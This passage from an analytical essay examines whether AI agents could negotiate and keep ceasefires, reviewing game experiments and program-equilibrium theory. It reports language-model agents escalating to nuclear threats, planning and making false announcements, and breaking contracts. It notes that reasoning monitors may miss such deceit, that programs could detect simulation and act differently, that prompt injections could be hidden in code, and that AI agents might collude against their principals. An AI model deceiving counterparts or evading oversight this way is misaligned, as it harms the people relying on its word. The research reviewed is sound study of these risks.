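The choice of model affected the outcome as much as the rules did. Across all versions of the experiment, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in conflict, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. But each model played only with copies of itself, so the experiment did not test whether Sonnet would remain as restrained against GPT-5.

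### Would the same agents do it again?

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about all of his findings. Repetition matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about escalation. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others, so a government that tested its agent only once could easily misjudge it.

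Jensen and colleagues also found far less nuclear use than Payne did. Every model recommended it in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, although threats were much more common. Part of the gap comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 46% of games would include it at least once. In Payne's study 95% did, so the scoring, the scenarios or the pressure of a live opponent probably also raised the rate.

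The country an agent represents also affects its advice. In otherwise identical scenarios, nuclear threats or use made up an average of 31% of the eight models' answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. But it means that two enemies could use the same model and still have agents that differ considerably in how often they advise nuclear threats or use.

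All three of Payne's models, including Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, also now have successors. Payne expected this and warned that newer versions might behave differently. Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, published in *War on the Rocks*, that such experiments have produced alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. Those headlines describe how particular models behaved under particular rules.

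Payne's game would need only a few changes to test a ceasefire more fairly. Each side could earn points for the forces and cities it still had at the end, so that a settlement could leave both better off. A model could offer to stop fighting if the other side stopped too, and fighting would continue until the other side accepted. Accidents could also happen after the agreement took effect. If the models still never proposed a ceasefire, the rules would be a much less likely explanation.

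## Whether agents keep announced commitments

In Payne's nuclear crises, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, so they could not use the signals to stop together. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let agents read each other's announcements before acting and recorded how often each agent did what it had announced.

### Six games with free announcements

Groups of five agents played each game for ten rounds. At the start of each round, every agent wrote a private plan for what it would do and what it would announce. The agents then made public announcements one after another, and each chose its action in private after seeing them all. After the round, each agent learned what the others had done and rated its trust in each of them from 1 to 5. The software added these ratings to the agent's next planning prompt. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty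 apart from the others' reactions.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. Of the 126 conditions, 18 used groups of a single model and 108 mixed two models. Each condition ran 20 times, which produced about 126,000 individual decisions.

The game closest to a ceasefire is the diner's dilemma. Five diners agree to split a bill equally. The cheap dish costs 2 and is worth 5 to the diner, while the expensive dish costs 8 and is worth 10. If everyone orders cheap, each diner gains 5 − 2 = 3. If everyone orders expensive, each gains 10 − 8 = 2. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra 6, which is 1.2, so switching gains them 3.8 whatever the others order. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each diner is tempted to make the choice that leaves the group worse off.

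In groups of a single model, the agents broke these percentages of their announcements:

| Game | The tension | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Expensive orders shift costs to others | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| Public goods | Everyone gains from a shared pool, but each gains by not paying in | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Tragedy of the commons | A lake collapses if the group catches too many fish | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
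| Volunteer's dilemma | Someone must bear a cost or all suffer a large loss | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| El Farol bar | A bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the group go | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

Every model's reliability depended on the game. Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another, and GPT-5.2 ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%. A government could not assume that an agent tested in one kind of negotiation would behave the same way in another.

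All three models did fairly well in the weakest-link game, where an agent earns more by keeping a promise if the others keep theirs. Each agent earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. If the other four choose the maximum effort of 5, an agent earns 5 by matching them and only 4 by choosing 4. The Claude agents always chose 5 and earned the maximum. The GPT agents broke few of their announced commitments but earned only 0.62 on average, presumably because they mostly announced and chose low effort. Two sides in a war would be in a similar position if each preferred a ceasefire as long as the other held its fire, and caution alone could then prevent one.

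### Broken announcements that hurt nobody

In the diner's dilemma, GPT and Llama agents broke almost the same share of their announcements. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so each earned 2.00. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so each earned 2.99, almost the full reward for cooperation. Although the Llama agents cooperated nearly every time, they gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, close to the lowest possible.

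The number of broken announcements is a poor measure of the harm they caused. In a war, announcing an attack that never comes could still be dangerous, because the enemy might strike first.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, sorted broken announcements by who gained and who lost. Nine models played the same six games once each and broke an average of 56.6% of the announcements the researchers had assigned to them. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by breaking an announcement without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at the group's expense. A surprise attack during a ceasefire would be a gain of the second kind. The lower rate is somewhat reassuring, but it is still far too high for an army to rely on such announcements.

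### What the private plans show

Most of the broken announcements in the repeated games were planned. In groups made up of a single model, the published figures imply that about 79% came from agents whose private plan already differed from their announcement. The share was over 99% for GPT and Llama in the diner's dilemma. The main exception was GPT in the volunteer's dilemma, where only 4.5% were planned and the agents mostly changed their plans after hearing the others.

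If these plans are accurate, a government could read its own agent's plan and catch a false promise before the agent sent it, but the enemy could not see the plan. A model's written plan also may not show what actually causes its action. The instructions may also have encouraged planned deception, since each agent was told to maximise its outcome and was asked separately what it would do and what it would say.

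The companion study suggests the opposite. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and rate how clearly each agent recognised that it was breaking one. For most models, the agents showed little or no recognition in the majority of cases. Those agents had not written the announcements themselves and gave only brief reasons, which may explain much of the difference between the studies. Still, a monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for signs of deceit could miss an agent that never mentions its promise.

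### Honesty without cooperation

Some groups became more honest with experience. In the diner's dilemma, the Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round and only 6% in the second, after which the rate stayed between 12% and 28%. Their earnings hardly moved from 2.00. They stopped promising to order the cheap meal but kept ordering the expensive one. Keeping announcements is therefore not evidence of cooperation, since an agent that truthfully announced every attack would also keep them.

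In the public goods game, agents sometimes cooperated more as they became more honest. Both GPT and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, compared with 7.50 if everyone contributed fully. GPT's ended at 5.03, about what agents earn when nobody contributes.

Other groups did not improve. GPT broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of the diner's dilemma, and the share it broke in the volunteer's dilemma rose from 10% to more than 30%. The published prompts never told the agents how many rounds to expect, so a known deadline cannot explain these results, though it could explain those in Chupilkin's games.

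A falling rate of broken promises is weak evidence that a ceasefire will last. An observer would also need to check what the agents were promising.

### One announcement, two readings

Opposing governments would probably use different models, so the groups that mixed models are the most relevant. In the diner's dilemma, Shi and colleagues placed one Llama agent among four GPT agents. When Llama announced first, it earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37 each.

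The payoffs show roughly how this happened. If Llama orders cheap while the other four order expensive, the bill is 2 + 4 × 8 = 34, and each diner pays 6.8. Llama gets 5 − 6.8 = −1.8, and each GPT agent gets 10 − 6.8 = 3.2. If all five order expensive, everyone gets 2. Suppose the GPT agents always order expensive and Llama orders cheap in 31% of rounds. Then the averages are:

- Llama: 0.31 × (−1.8) + 0.69 × 2 = 0.82
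- each GPT agent: 0.31 × 3.2 + 0.69 × 2 = 2.37

The GPT agents had a deception rate of 79%, so they were usually promising to order cheaply. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated such promises as binding and adjusted its order to them, while GPT treated announcements as cheap talk. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Letting Llama announce last, after it had seen every other announcement, lowered its average to 0.23.

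The agents never reported how they understood an announcement, though. Shi and colleagues inferred it from their play, and the inference is weaker for another pairing. One Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02, compared with 2.62 for each Claude agent. By the same arithmetic, Llama ordered cheap in about 52% of rounds. But the Claude agents' deception rate was only 14%, so they usually announced that they would order expensive. Much of Llama's loss must have come from cooperating with agents that had said they would not. Its choices look more like the habit it showed among its own copies, of ordering cheap whatever anyone announced, than like misplaced trust.

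Which model did better also depended on the group. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents came out ahead by 2.85, a reversal that the paper's discussion does not explain. It would therefore be a mistake to treat one model as generally easier to deceive.

In the diner's dilemma, Claude and GPT both ordered the expensive dish and earned about 2.00, so neither exploited the other. Shi and colleagues report that both made false promises at first but were announcing their orders truthfully by the fourth round. The averages suggest this holds when Claude is in the majority. But in groups with four GPT agents and one Claude, GPT's deception rate averaged at least 66% over the ten rounds, which would be impossible if it had fallen to zero by the fourth.

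Two armies could reduce misunderstandings by defining their messages in advance, as the American and Soviet navies did. The experiment did not define what an announcement meant, and Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether explicit definitions would help. But definitions would not remove the temptation to break a promise.

Experience could help agents learn whom to believe. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents that carried trust ratings from one negotiation to the next identified a hidden adversary within a few games. That might be fast enough for a series of short local pauses, but it would be too slow if the first violation were a major offensive.

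### When agents write the agreement themselves

An announcement in a game is a weaker commitment than a contract negotiated by both sides. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested negotiated contracts. A customer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language, with nothing to force either of them to comply. They then carried it out over several weeks of payments and production, during which prices changed and goods spoiled or went missing.

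The agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs, depending on the model and conditions. Violations persisted even when the contracts were easier to fulfil, which means many of them were a choice. Telling the agents not to defect, or giving them an incentive to comply, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned considerably less.

As with the pricing agents, a few lines of instruction made a large difference, but a government that planned to cheat could leave them out or change them during the ceasefire. This is one reason to look for promises that software enforces and the other side can inspect.

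The contracts were often poor when conditions were unpredictable. In one such setting, only three of nine model pairings negotiated terms that benefited both sides. The agents also rarely added clauses for things going wrong unless the researchers prompted them to. A ceasefire would need such clauses to cover cases like a unit missing the order or a drone malfunctioning.

### Deals that fail without a broken promise

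In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents representing six invented countries negotiated tariffs and shares of each other's markets. Once both sides had signed, software checked the terms and put them into effect, so the agents had no opportunity to cheat. The benchmark therefore does not test whether agents keep promises, but it does show what can go wrong when they cannot back out.

Some deals never took effect because the agents had agreed on something too vague or impossible to carry out. Others took effect but delivered too little. Suppose a country can export 100 units and has promised 80 to each of two buyers. If both have equal priority, the software gives each 50. In one published case, two countries reached a broad and friendly agreement on machinery exports, but the exporter's shortfall against its target fell only from 24% to 21%. With a narrower agreement on a specific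 share and tariff, it fell to 10%.

Kong and colleagues argue that the number of agreements is a poor guide to their value. A simple agent based on GPT-4o-mini reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 out of 100 on the benchmark's measure of economic health. Their improved agent reached agreement 85% of the time and scored 68.8. Yet across all five agents, those that agreed more often also scored higher, so the agreement rate was still informative. The paper does not report what share of the accepted deals took effect, which would be the most useful figure for a ceasefire.

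*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies a related failure, in which an agent makes a promise it never had the means to keep. An agent might offer to stop all fire along a front when it can get orders to only half of the batteries there. The other side would see shells landing after the deadline and could not tell whether the agent had lied or overestimated its control. An automatic check like the one in *TradeWar* could prevent some of these cases by blocking any offer that covers units whose commanders have not confirmed that they can receive the order.

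## Programs that read each other before acting

An agent that hears only an announcement cannot see how the other side will decide. If both sides leave the decision to software, they could exchange source code, the written instructions that determine what each program does. Each program could then examine the other before acting and hold its fire only if the other will do the same. In theory, this can make a truce stable even in a single encounter, where neither side can retaliate later.

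### A game between programs

In a single round of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides attack and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced a version in which the players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs its side's move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes and extends this version.

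Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing its program while the other side's program stayed the same. In the ordinary game, a side that switches from restraint to attack gains 2, because the other side's move does not change. In the program game, that side would have to submit a different program, and the other program could read the new code and respond by attacking.

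Tennenholtz proved that a wide range of outcomes can be stable in this way, provided each side gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to harm it, which here is 1. Mutual restraint meets this condition, and so does a lopsided truce in which A always holds its fire and B attacks half the time, which gives A 1.5 and B 4. Two programs that ignore each other's code and always attack are also in equilibrium. Reading code therefore makes a truce possible, but the two sides still have to choose among the possible deals.

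### Matching code exactly

The simplest peaceful program, CliqueBot, compares its opponent's source code with its own. It holds its fire if the two are identical and attacks otherwise. If both sides submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If B replaces its copy with anything else, A's CliqueBot attacks and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to change. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that two researchers had each described such a program in the 1980s.

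CliqueBot compares the text of programs and ignores their behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make two copies attack each other, although a comment is a note for human readers and doesn't change what a program does. A government could give its program a list of acceptable opponents, but people would have to check every entry beforehand.

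Needing identical programs is less of a handicap for a ceasefire than for strangers meeting on the internet, because two governments could agree on one file through a mediator, and anyone can check whether two files match. But they would have to settle every detail in advance, and a side that corrected a bug without telling the other would come under attack.

### Proving that the other side will hold its fire

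A more flexible program looks at what its opponent will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call theirs DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot. It checks whether any string of characters up to a fixed length is a valid mathematical proof that the opponent will hold its fire against it. It holds its fire if it finds such a proof and attacks otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never holds its fire against an opponent that attacks.

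When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both programs hold their fire, provided that the length limit is large enough. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 graduate students and faculty members in computer science what would happen, and around 95% guessed that both proof searches would fail and both programs would attack. Each program needs a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, so the reasoning seems to go round forever.

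The reason is a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" for some statement X, it can also prove X itself. Here, X is "both programs will hold their fire". The if-then statement is easy to prove from the programs' code, because if X has a proof, both searches will find it and both programs will hold their fire, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and hold their fire.

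This can look like a trick, because the conclusion seems to support itself. Critch and colleagues outline why it works, using a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Write the sentence S: "If the programs verify this sentence, both will hold their fire."
2. Suppose the programs verify S. They can also verify that they have done so, which meets the condition in S. Together, these facts give them a proof that both will hold their fire.
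3. Each program acts on such a proof, so both really do hold their fire. This shows that verifying S leads to a truce, which is what S states. Steps 2 and 3 are therefore a proof of S.
4. The programs can find this proof. They have then verified S, and both hold their fire.

The argument depends on how both programs respond to a proof, and a small change in their design reverses the outcome. CupodBot holds its fire unless it finds a proof that its opponent will attack. Two CupodBots attack each other, even though CupodBot looks more peaceful than DupocBot, because the same reasoning applies when X is "both programs will attack". When the two kinds meet, DupocBot attacks and CupodBot holds its fire, a result that *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) established for the proof system it defines. A government that wants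 a truce should therefore make its program hold its fire only if it finds a proof that its opponent will do the same. Critch and colleagues also warn that two institutions at peace mainly because neither understands the other could start fighting once they open their procedures to each other.

DupocBot can cooperate with programs that are not exact copies of it. Barasz and colleagues earlier studied much the same idea under the name FairBot, and showed that two versions written in different programming languages will still hold their fire. Critch and colleagues also describe a version that does not require certainty. It looks for a proof that its opponent will hold its fire with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, holds its own fire with probability *q*. Two of these programs will both hold their fire with a probability of at least 2*q* − 1, or 90% if *q* is 95%.

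#### Where proof breaks down

The search for a proof can be impractically slow. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 10²⁰ strings of length ten, and ten characters are too few to prove even that a program which always attacks will attack. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try the most promising proofs first. If both programs began with the right proof, they would finish in a fraction of a second. In 2022 the researchers left open whether two DupocBots could run on an ordinary computer, but expected that they could. Duclaux and colleagues still worked out the results of such encounters mathematically, because running the full searches was impractical.

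DupocBot also attacks peaceful opponents if it cannot prove that they will hold their fire. Critch and colleagues give the example of "spaghetti code", which is too tangled to analyse within the length limit. Even a short program may be too hard to predict. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot, attacks if it finds one, and otherwise holds its fire. Against DupocBot, the search fails and the program holds its fire. But to predict this, DupocBot must prove that the search will fail, and whether such a proof fits within its length limit depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics. If it does not fit, DupocBot attacks.

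Barasz and colleagues instead criticize FairBot, a relative of DupocBot, for holding its fire against a program that never attacks, when attacking would bring a payoff of 5 instead of 3. Their alternative, PrudentBot, holds its fire only if it can prove both that the opponent will do the same and that the opponent would attack a program that always attacks. Two PrudentBots keep the peace with each other, but they attack any program that is peaceful unconditionally. For two governments that want a truce, FairBot's restraint toward such programs is an advantage.

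### Running the other program

The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses no proofs. With a small probability, such as 5%, it holds its fire without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and does what the opponent did in the simulation.

The 5% chance keeps two of these programs from simulating each other forever. Each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain contains 20 programs on average, counting the first. The last program holds its fire, the program that simulated it does the same, and so on up the chain, so both sides always hold their fire. Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, except that here the earlier rounds take place only inside the simulations.

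Against a program that always attacks, Oesterheld's program holds its fire 5% of the time and attacks otherwise. The attacker earns

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2

on average, compared with the 3 it would get by keeping the peace. Oesterheld's program averages 0.95 in these encounters, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always attacking. A lower probability of unconditional restraint reduces this loss but lengthens the chain. At 1%, the average chain has 100 programs.

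Simulation has two large advantages over proof. It treats programs that behave alike in the same way, however they are written, and it works on programs too complicated to analyse. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a simulating program and a proof-seeking one will cooperate with each other. How much computation these programs need and how they treat unconditionally peaceful opponents are still under discussion, including in the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

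#### Random attacks, fake peace and third parties

A program may not do what it did in a simulation. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 20 instead of 5, and B's program decides by a fresh coin toss whether to attack. In half of the simulations, B holds its fire and Oesterheld's program copies it. Because Oesterheld's program also holds its fire unconditionally 5% of the time, it does so 52.5% of the time overall. B then averages almost 6.3, more than twice what it would get from peace. At the original payoff of 5, occasional attacks would leave B worse off than peace, so the weakness is greatest where a single attack could decide the war. Cooper and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a version that can detect when a simulated program has used private random numbers and can punish it for doing so.

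The theory also assumes that a program cannot detect when it is being simulated. Military software might detect a simulation from silent radios or a wrong clock, then hold its fire there and attack in reality. An opponent could also submit a program that never finishes, so each side would need a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires.

With three parties, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, each simulation triggers an average of 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 more, which makes about 613 at the tenth level alone. Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent avoids this, but then a program that sees an attack may be unable to tell whether the attack is aggression or a response to the third party. Monitors in eastern Ukraine had much the same difficulty identifying return fire.

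Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They prove that such programs can reach almost every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Without the shared numbers, some of those outcomes are impossible for any program that relies on simulation. Enemies would need a source of random numbers that neither could predict or influence, perhaps one that a neutral country publishes.

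### Language models as readers and writers of code

Language models can read ordinary code without constructing a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers removed comments and disguised revealing names so that a model could not simply recognise a label such as "tit for tat". OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, at 88%. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models were less accurate on strategies that sometimes act at random.

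That accuracy is impressive, but an army relying on it would misjudge about one program in eight. The strategies came from a public research library, whose contributors, unlike an enemy, had no reason to disguise what their code did. The test also used a fixed, harmless opponent, so the models never had to work out how a program would respond to their own. Newer models probably read code better, but an enemy could also use them to write more deceptive code. If a language model reads the code, the enemy could also put a prompt injection in a comment or a variable name, as it could in any other message.

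Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents, all running on the model Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a program that played ten rounds of a game. From the second stage onwards, agents could study their opponent's previous code before writing their own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

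The researchers used GPT-4o to judge what each program was meant to do. The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that often wrote feints, code mainly meant to mislead. They did not earn much more than the agents they faced. Agents instructed to cooperate lost a moderate amount to the others. The researchers then used the scores to calculate which types would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, agents that only maximised their score displaced both types.

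During play, the agents' programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and far less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's moves and ignore its code. Each program played ten rounds, so it could retaliate against a defection in a later round and had little need to read the opponent's code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a single encounter, where reading code would matter most.

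### Seeing only part of the other program

Enemies are unlikely to show each other everything, so Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that see each other only in part. They used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so each side is still tempted to defect.

They began with programs that could see each other completely. Some equilibria had full cooperation, some had none, and one had partial cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each side used DupocBot at least one-ninth of the time. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot was the only survivor in some, but in most it coexisted with a program that always cooperates and a version of tit for tat.

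Under partial transparency, a program receives a list of probabilities, one for each program it might be facing, instead of its opponent's code. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a high enough combined probability. Duclaux and colleagues call this threshold "caution". They measure transparency from 0, where the list reveals nothing about the opponent, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly.

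More transparency raised both the cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that evolved, apart from a few narrow ranges at low transparency. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on how the programs behave, cooperation appeared abruptly. Every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on similarities in the code. With caution at 1, cooperation required full transparency.

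These figures depend on an assumption about the unsolved proof-length problem. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but there was no single threshold.

Enemies would probably need to reveal far more than the thresholds of 7% or 14%. A program with caution at 0.5 holds its fire on even odds, and few commanders would accept that if a surprise attack could destroy them. They would want caution close to 1, where the programs have to reveal nearly everything. The signals in the experiment were also honest because the researchers decided what each program could see, whereas an enemy would choose what to hide.

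Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem that shows why this matters. Suppose each side can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the enemy but makes a different move. Then the only stable outcomes, if neither side chooses its program at random, are those of the ordinary game, which here means that both attack. It does not help to see 90% of a program if the remaining 10% decides whether to attack. Testing has the same limitation. If A can only try out B's program on sample situations, B can write one that passes every test and attacks in a situation A did not try. (Duclaux and colleagues themselves are mainly worried about AI agents that cooperate against their principals' wishes, so they see a case for restricting transparency.)

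### What an army would have to submit

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, whereas a frontier AI model's behaviour comes mainly from billions of numerical weights. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such networks as incomprehensible to other agents. DupocBot would almost certainly find no proof about such a network, and so attack. CliqueBot could compare two files of weights, but a match would not be enough, because two copies of one model can behave differently under different instructions.

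Simulation would still work in principle, because B can run A's model without understanding it. But to make its promise credible this way, A would have to give B a complete working copy of the model, along with its instructions. A would then lose its bargaining position, because B could question the copy millions of times, looking for a prompt injection that works or for the worst terms A would accept.

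Lin and colleagues propose that agents act through readable source code instead, with a language model to write and interpret it. A large model could negotiate in private, and its government would then submit a short program that determines what its forces do. The program might order every unit in one sector to hold its fire from 06:00 to 18:00 if the enemy's program will do the same. Lin and colleagues tested the approach only on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, so their results do not show how it would work between enemies.

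Proving things about a program this short is realistic. Duclaux and colleagues used proof-checking software to confirm their results about individual encounters, except those that depend on the unsolved problem. This took about two months and 159,000 lines of formal code, most of it written by AI agents. That is a lot of work for a small set of toy programs, though much of it went into foundations that others can reuse. No method can verify every possible program, but two governments could agree to write theirs in a restricted form that makes proof easier.

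#### Who else can give the order

Each side would need proof that the program it has read is the one the other side is running, which special hardware would have to provide. It would also need proof that nothing else commands the other side's forces. If B's generals can order an attack by telephone, B can submit a peaceful program and attack anyway. That would return both sides to the ordinary game, just as a hidden change to the program would.

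Suppose B keeps a secret line of command and plans to use it. If A's inspectors find it before the truce begins, A attacks and B gets 1. If they miss it, B gets 5. When the inspectors have a probability *v* of finding it, B expects 5 − 4*v* from cheating and 3 from keeping the peace. Peace is therefore at least as good for B only if *v* is at least 50%. If a successful surprise attack is worth 20 to B instead of 5, *v* must be about 89% or higher.

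If a drone takes all its orders from software, engineers could in principle make it accept a firing order only when the agreed program has signed it. A would still have to inspect B's drones, or trust a neutral party to do so, and B would have to let outsiders examine some of its most secret equipment. Soldiers with rifles can't be restricted this way. The restriction would also have to bind B's own commanders, because a general who can overrule the program in an emergency can also overrule it to launch an offensive. A government that insists on human control would therefore have to give up part of the guarantee.

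Critch and colleagues conjecture that human institutions might do something similar. Each would adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and would then let the other inspect its rules, culture and personnel. Both would sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. Nothing would enforce the statement, and it would work only because each side already has a policy of acting on it. Armies at war are among the institutions least likely to let each other inspect their personnel.

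The lock would also have to last as long as the ceasefire. If B can replace its program an hour after A has read it, A is relying on an ordinary promise again. A program locked for the whole ceasefire could solve part of the commitment problem, for example by keeping B's drones out of a border zone even as B grows stronger. But it could limit only the forces it controls, and B's factories could still make shells.

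Finally, a proof about a program covers only how it responds to its inputs. Most governments would want a self-defence exception that lets the program return fire if its sensors report an attack. B controls its own sensors, so it could feed its program a false report and escape the truce without changing the code. The two programs could require both sides' sensors to confirm an attack before either returned fire, but then a real attacker could withhold its confirmation to stop the other side's program from responding.

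## Hidden strength and incompatible demands

A program that the enemy can read and nobody can alter makes a promise believable, but the two sides still have to agree on a deal. In the running example, the territory is worth 100, A expects 50 from fighting on and B expects 30, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. They can fail to agree on any of these splits even if neither can break its word. B may offer too little because it doesn't know how strong A is. Or the two may know everything about each other and still bind themselves to demands that add up to more than 100.

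### Why bargainers with secrets miss good deals

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that hidden information can make some failures unavoidable, no matter how the negotiation is designed. In their theorem, a seller and a buyer each know privately what an item is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 50 to the seller and 80 to the buyer. The seller gains by claiming a higher figure and the buyer by claiming a lower one, and if both exaggerate too far, the sale falls through.

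One way to make honesty safe is to base each side's price only on the other side's claim. The buyer would pay what the seller says the item is worth, 50, and the seller would receive what the buyer says it is worth, 80. Neither could gain by lying, but an outsider would have to supply the missing 30. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that without an outside subsidy, if both sides are free to walk away, any procedure will miss some sales that would have benefited both.

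In the textbook case, each side's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The best possible procedure completes a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those sales offer the smallest gains, so the total benefit falls by only about 16%.

The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that neither side can prove its own, and that both sides care only about their average gain. The possible values must also overlap, so that the two cannot be sure beforehand that a sale is worthwhile. Wars often don't meet this last condition. In Fearon's model a worthwhile deal always exists, because peace saves both sides the cost of fighting. If A and B agree that A would win with probability 0.6 and hide only their costs, they can split the territory 60–40. War would give A less than 60% of the territory's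 value and B less than 40% once they subtract their costs, however small.

Hidden strength causes more trouble. Suppose A may be strong, with a 0.6 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.35 chance. Fighting costs each side 10, and B thinks there is only a 10% chance that A is strong. A weak A can always imitate a strong one, so an arrangement that prevents war in every case has to give both kinds of A the same share on average. A strong A will not take less than 50. But B expects

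0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 55 = 52.5

from war, so it will not leave A more than 47.5. No negotiating procedure can guarantee peace here unless A can prove its strength. The same is true whenever B puts the chance that A is strong below 20%.

### When proof of strength shows where to strike

If A can prove its strength, the problem often disappears. If armies came in ten grades, for example, an army of the top grade would gain by proving it, since B would otherwise treat it as average. B would then know that a silent army is not of the top grade, which would give armies of the next grade down a reason to prove their strength too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the weakest armies stayed silent.

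Unravelling can fail if disclosure is costly or if B is unsure whether A can prove anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, focus on a case closer to war, in which the proof reveals more than strength. In their example, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, a country has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors confirming the country's strength would also learn where the weak point was.

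Suppose B gains 15 by striking A's weak point, which costs A 20, but loses 25 if it strikes the wrong place. B can strike whether or not the two sides reach a deal. Without an inspection, B has an even chance of guessing right and would lose 5 on average, so it holds back.

If a strong A admits the inspectors, B learns that A will settle for 50 and offers exactly that. B then strikes the weak point, which leaves A with 30. A can get 50 by refusing the inspection and fighting, so it refuses. B still thinks A is probably weak and offers 25, and they go to war. Japan had a similar difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904.

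### Secrets for a counterpart that cannot exploit them

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. As in program equilibrium, each side submits a binding program that can read the other's. The program decides what its side does and also whether to disclose its side's secrets. In the example, A and B could both submit a program with these steps:

1. Read the other side's program.
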